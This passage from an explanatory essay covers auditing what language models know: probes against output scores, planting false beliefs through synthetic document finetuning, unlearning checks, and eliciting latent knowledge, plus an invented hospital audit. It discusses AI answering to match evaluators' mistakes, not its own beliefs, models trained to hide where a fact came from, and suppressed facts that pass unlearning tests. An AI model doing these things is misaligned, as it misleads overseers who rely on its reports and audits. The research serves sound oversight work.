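The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability that it will produce the answer or the probability that it will write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

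For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When the answers were ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, "BMW" came first and the right answer ranked higher in only three pairs, so K was 0.375. Ranking by the probability of "True" put the right answer higher in five pairs. The probe did so in all eight, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

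The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap in K was 40% (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5), and it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe scored that answer above every wrong one.

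These results are evidence against treating a thousand wrong answers as proof of ignorance, but weaker evidence that the model believes the right answer. A model that knows only that a novelist was Norwegian could rank many pairs correctly by preferring Norwegian names. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. The experiment also used only one wording of each question, while the definition averages over many.

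Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, think that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is fairly easy to uncover. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. It answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, and the gap between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" did so 89% of the time. The model favoured "YES" for every conclusion, but more strongly for valid ones. Moving the cut-off between the two answers by a fixed amount raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

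Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons a model may fail to show what it knows. The information may be in its output probabilities but on the wrong side of the cut-off, it may be only in the activations, where a probe can find it, or neither the output probabilities nor the probe may reveal it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared. But their tasks were artificial puzzles, and recalling facts, such as who married whom, may work differently. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may need only the right prompt to state hidden facts like those in Gekhman's study.

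Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear formula fitted to a model's activations often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations improved error detection only slightly when the detector already used information from the output. An auditor who can see token probabilities may therefore get much of the benefit of examining activations.

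### Planting a fact and looking for it

Auditors could test their methods on a model whose beliefs they already knew. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to plant 24 false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B and measured how deeply they took hold. The beliefs ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, and the second was a newer method related to the edit that changed where a model located the Eiffel Tower. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true.

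Their tests covered three aspects of belief:

- Generality: does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: does it keep the belief under pressure? The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
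- Internal representation: does a truth probe classify the planted claim as true and the real fact as false?

Editing did badly on all three tests. Prompted models used the planted facts in other tasks and usually passed the standard truth probe, but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents generally did well on all three, except with the most absurd claims. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

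An auditor who relied on the standard probe would have credited the prompted models with beliefs that the models abandoned under pressure. Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible of those planted with documents. But the team warns that a probe may detect a difference between planted falsehoods and truths even when the model believes the falsehoods. This probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, perhaps because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise.

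Planted facts don't give auditors an answer key either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that someone still has to check whether the planting worked, which is much the same problem as finding out whether any other model has a belief.

A test can also lose its value if developers train on it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. After training on documents about 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before. They then rewarded it for acting on a fact without saying where the fact came from. Its score on their measure of belief rose further, but they caution that the measure became harder to trust because the model may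 have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt.

### Certifying that a fact is gone

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget private or dangerous information, a process called unlearning. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes certificates which state that the result is statistically close to a model retrained without the data. In the usual form, for any set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

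and the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match, and if both are zero, the match is exact. Such a certificate concerns the data, not the knowledge. A model that never saw a certain recipe might still work it out from chemistry textbooks. The proofs also rely on assumptions that may not hold for complex models.

Testing the model directly has problems too. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught models made-up facts to compare unlearned models with ones that had never learned them. Some unlearned models did well on the questions that had guided the unlearning but retained other facts they should have lost. The researchers' screening test, which used facts held back from the unlearning, rejected all 45 models that still had the facts and accepted 44 of 45 that had never learned them. But it caught only 35 of 45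 in which the facts were suppressed instead of removed. Yang and Yeung therefore hold that a model must pass the test, but that passing doesn't prove the facts are gone.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

It would be simpler to train a model to be honest and then ask it what it knows. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". It is hardest when the model knows more than its questioners, because they cannot check its answers.

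Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme that gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly. Someone who reports a credence of x in a statement receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 70% confident can expect 79 cents on average if she says so, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. A language model can't collect the money and may not be motivated by it. Developers also need the model to stay honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

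In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and is trained to answer questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but they cannot directly check whether it was sunny, because no instrument records sunshine. The AI may still have a good idea, because sunshine affects the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable and truthful if it is correct, so an honest answer can be wrong.

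To extend their example, suppose the developers judge answers about sunshine by guessing from the measurements themselves, and that they always guess correctly during training. An AI that reports its own best guess about the sunshine would get a perfect score, but so would an AI that predicts what the developers will guess. Later, warm air arrives under thick cloud, and the developers would guess that it was sunny. The first AI, which is honest, recognises the pattern and answers that it was cloudy, while the second answers that it was sunny, even if it also recognises the pattern.

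Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. If the evaluators make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible score will repeat those mistakes instead of answering honestly. If they make none during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that imitates the evaluators. The second proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluators' verdict. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an AI gets the same score whichever one it pursues.

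The second result depends mainly on the assumption that the training method has no bias between AIs that perform perfectly in training. Real training methods do have biases, for example towards solutions that are easier to learn, and these might favour honesty or imitation. The theorem shows that imitation is possible, not that it is likely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about sunshine means the same to both. They represent the AI's beliefs as a causal model and do not choose between the theories of belief.

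The theorem does not rule out training that uses more than behaviour. If developers could read the AI's belief about sunshine from its activations, they could reward answers that match it. But as Sutradhar and Roger describe, the training might change what the reading means without making the AI more honest.

An auditor who only asks questions is in a similar position to the developers. If she checks only the answers she can verify, the honest weather reporter and the imitator both pass. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make a related point about invented answers. If a model summarises a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto and the auditor lacks the resources to look it up, she cannot tell from the summary whether the study exists. In their tests, asking the model how sure it was made matters worse, because four families of models expressed more confidence in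 fabrications than in correct answers. Token probabilities were a better guide than any feature of the text they tried, but still far from perfect.

### An invented audit

Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a model knows that patients taking felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, should avoid grapefruit juice. An auditor asks the model which juice these patients should avoid, using 20 different wordings. The model answers grapefruit for 12 wordings and orange or cranberry for the other eight. For each wording, she then asks whether each of five juices is the right answer and ranks the juices by the probability the model gives to "True". Grapefruit ranks first for 19 of the 20 wordings. Finally, she applies a probe to the model's activations for a sentence stating the fact, and the probe classifies the sentence as true. When she shifts those activations towards the pattern for false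 statements, the model stops naming grapefruit.

A dispositionalist would probably call this an in-between case. The model recognises the answer more reliably than it recalls it, as Schwitzgebel did with his old telephone number. If the eight questions it failed all used a confusing brand name, the wording may have masked what the model knows. If they were plain questions, 12 correct answers out of 20 is too inconsistent to count as Schwitzgebel's belief*.

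An interpretationist would look for the best explanation of both sets of answers. The model may believe the fact but sometimes fail to retrieve it, or it may have no belief about felodipine and just associate grapefruit with warnings about medicines. The auditor can test this by asking about drugs that grapefruit does not affect. If the model ranks grapefruit first for those too, the second explanation is better. If it doesn't, an interpretationist should say that the model believes the fact.

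A representationalist would be most inclined to say yes, since a state that seems to have the right content affects the answer. She would first check the state against Herrmann and Levinstein's other standards, such as whether the probe reads "false" for the negated sentence. She would also check what the probe reads during the eight failures. If it still reads "true", she could say that the model had the belief all along and failed to express it. She would still have to decide whether the belief is knowledge. The belief may have been stable even though the model's answer could easily have been wrong.

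The hospital's patients will see only the answers, so the auditor should report that the model cannot be relied on for this fact, whatever the probe shows. If the fact were instead a step in making a poison, and the developer claimed to have removed it from the model, one right answer out of 20 would be enough to reject the claim.

The choice is harder if the model never answers correctly but the ranking and the internal state remain. An auditor who counts only the model's behavior in ordinary use would pass it, while one who counts internal states would fail it. The second auditor would have a practical reason if the developer planned to release the weights, because anyone could then try to recover the answer with further training. An auditor needs to choose her standard before she sees the results, because afterwards she could defend whichever verdict the client wanted.
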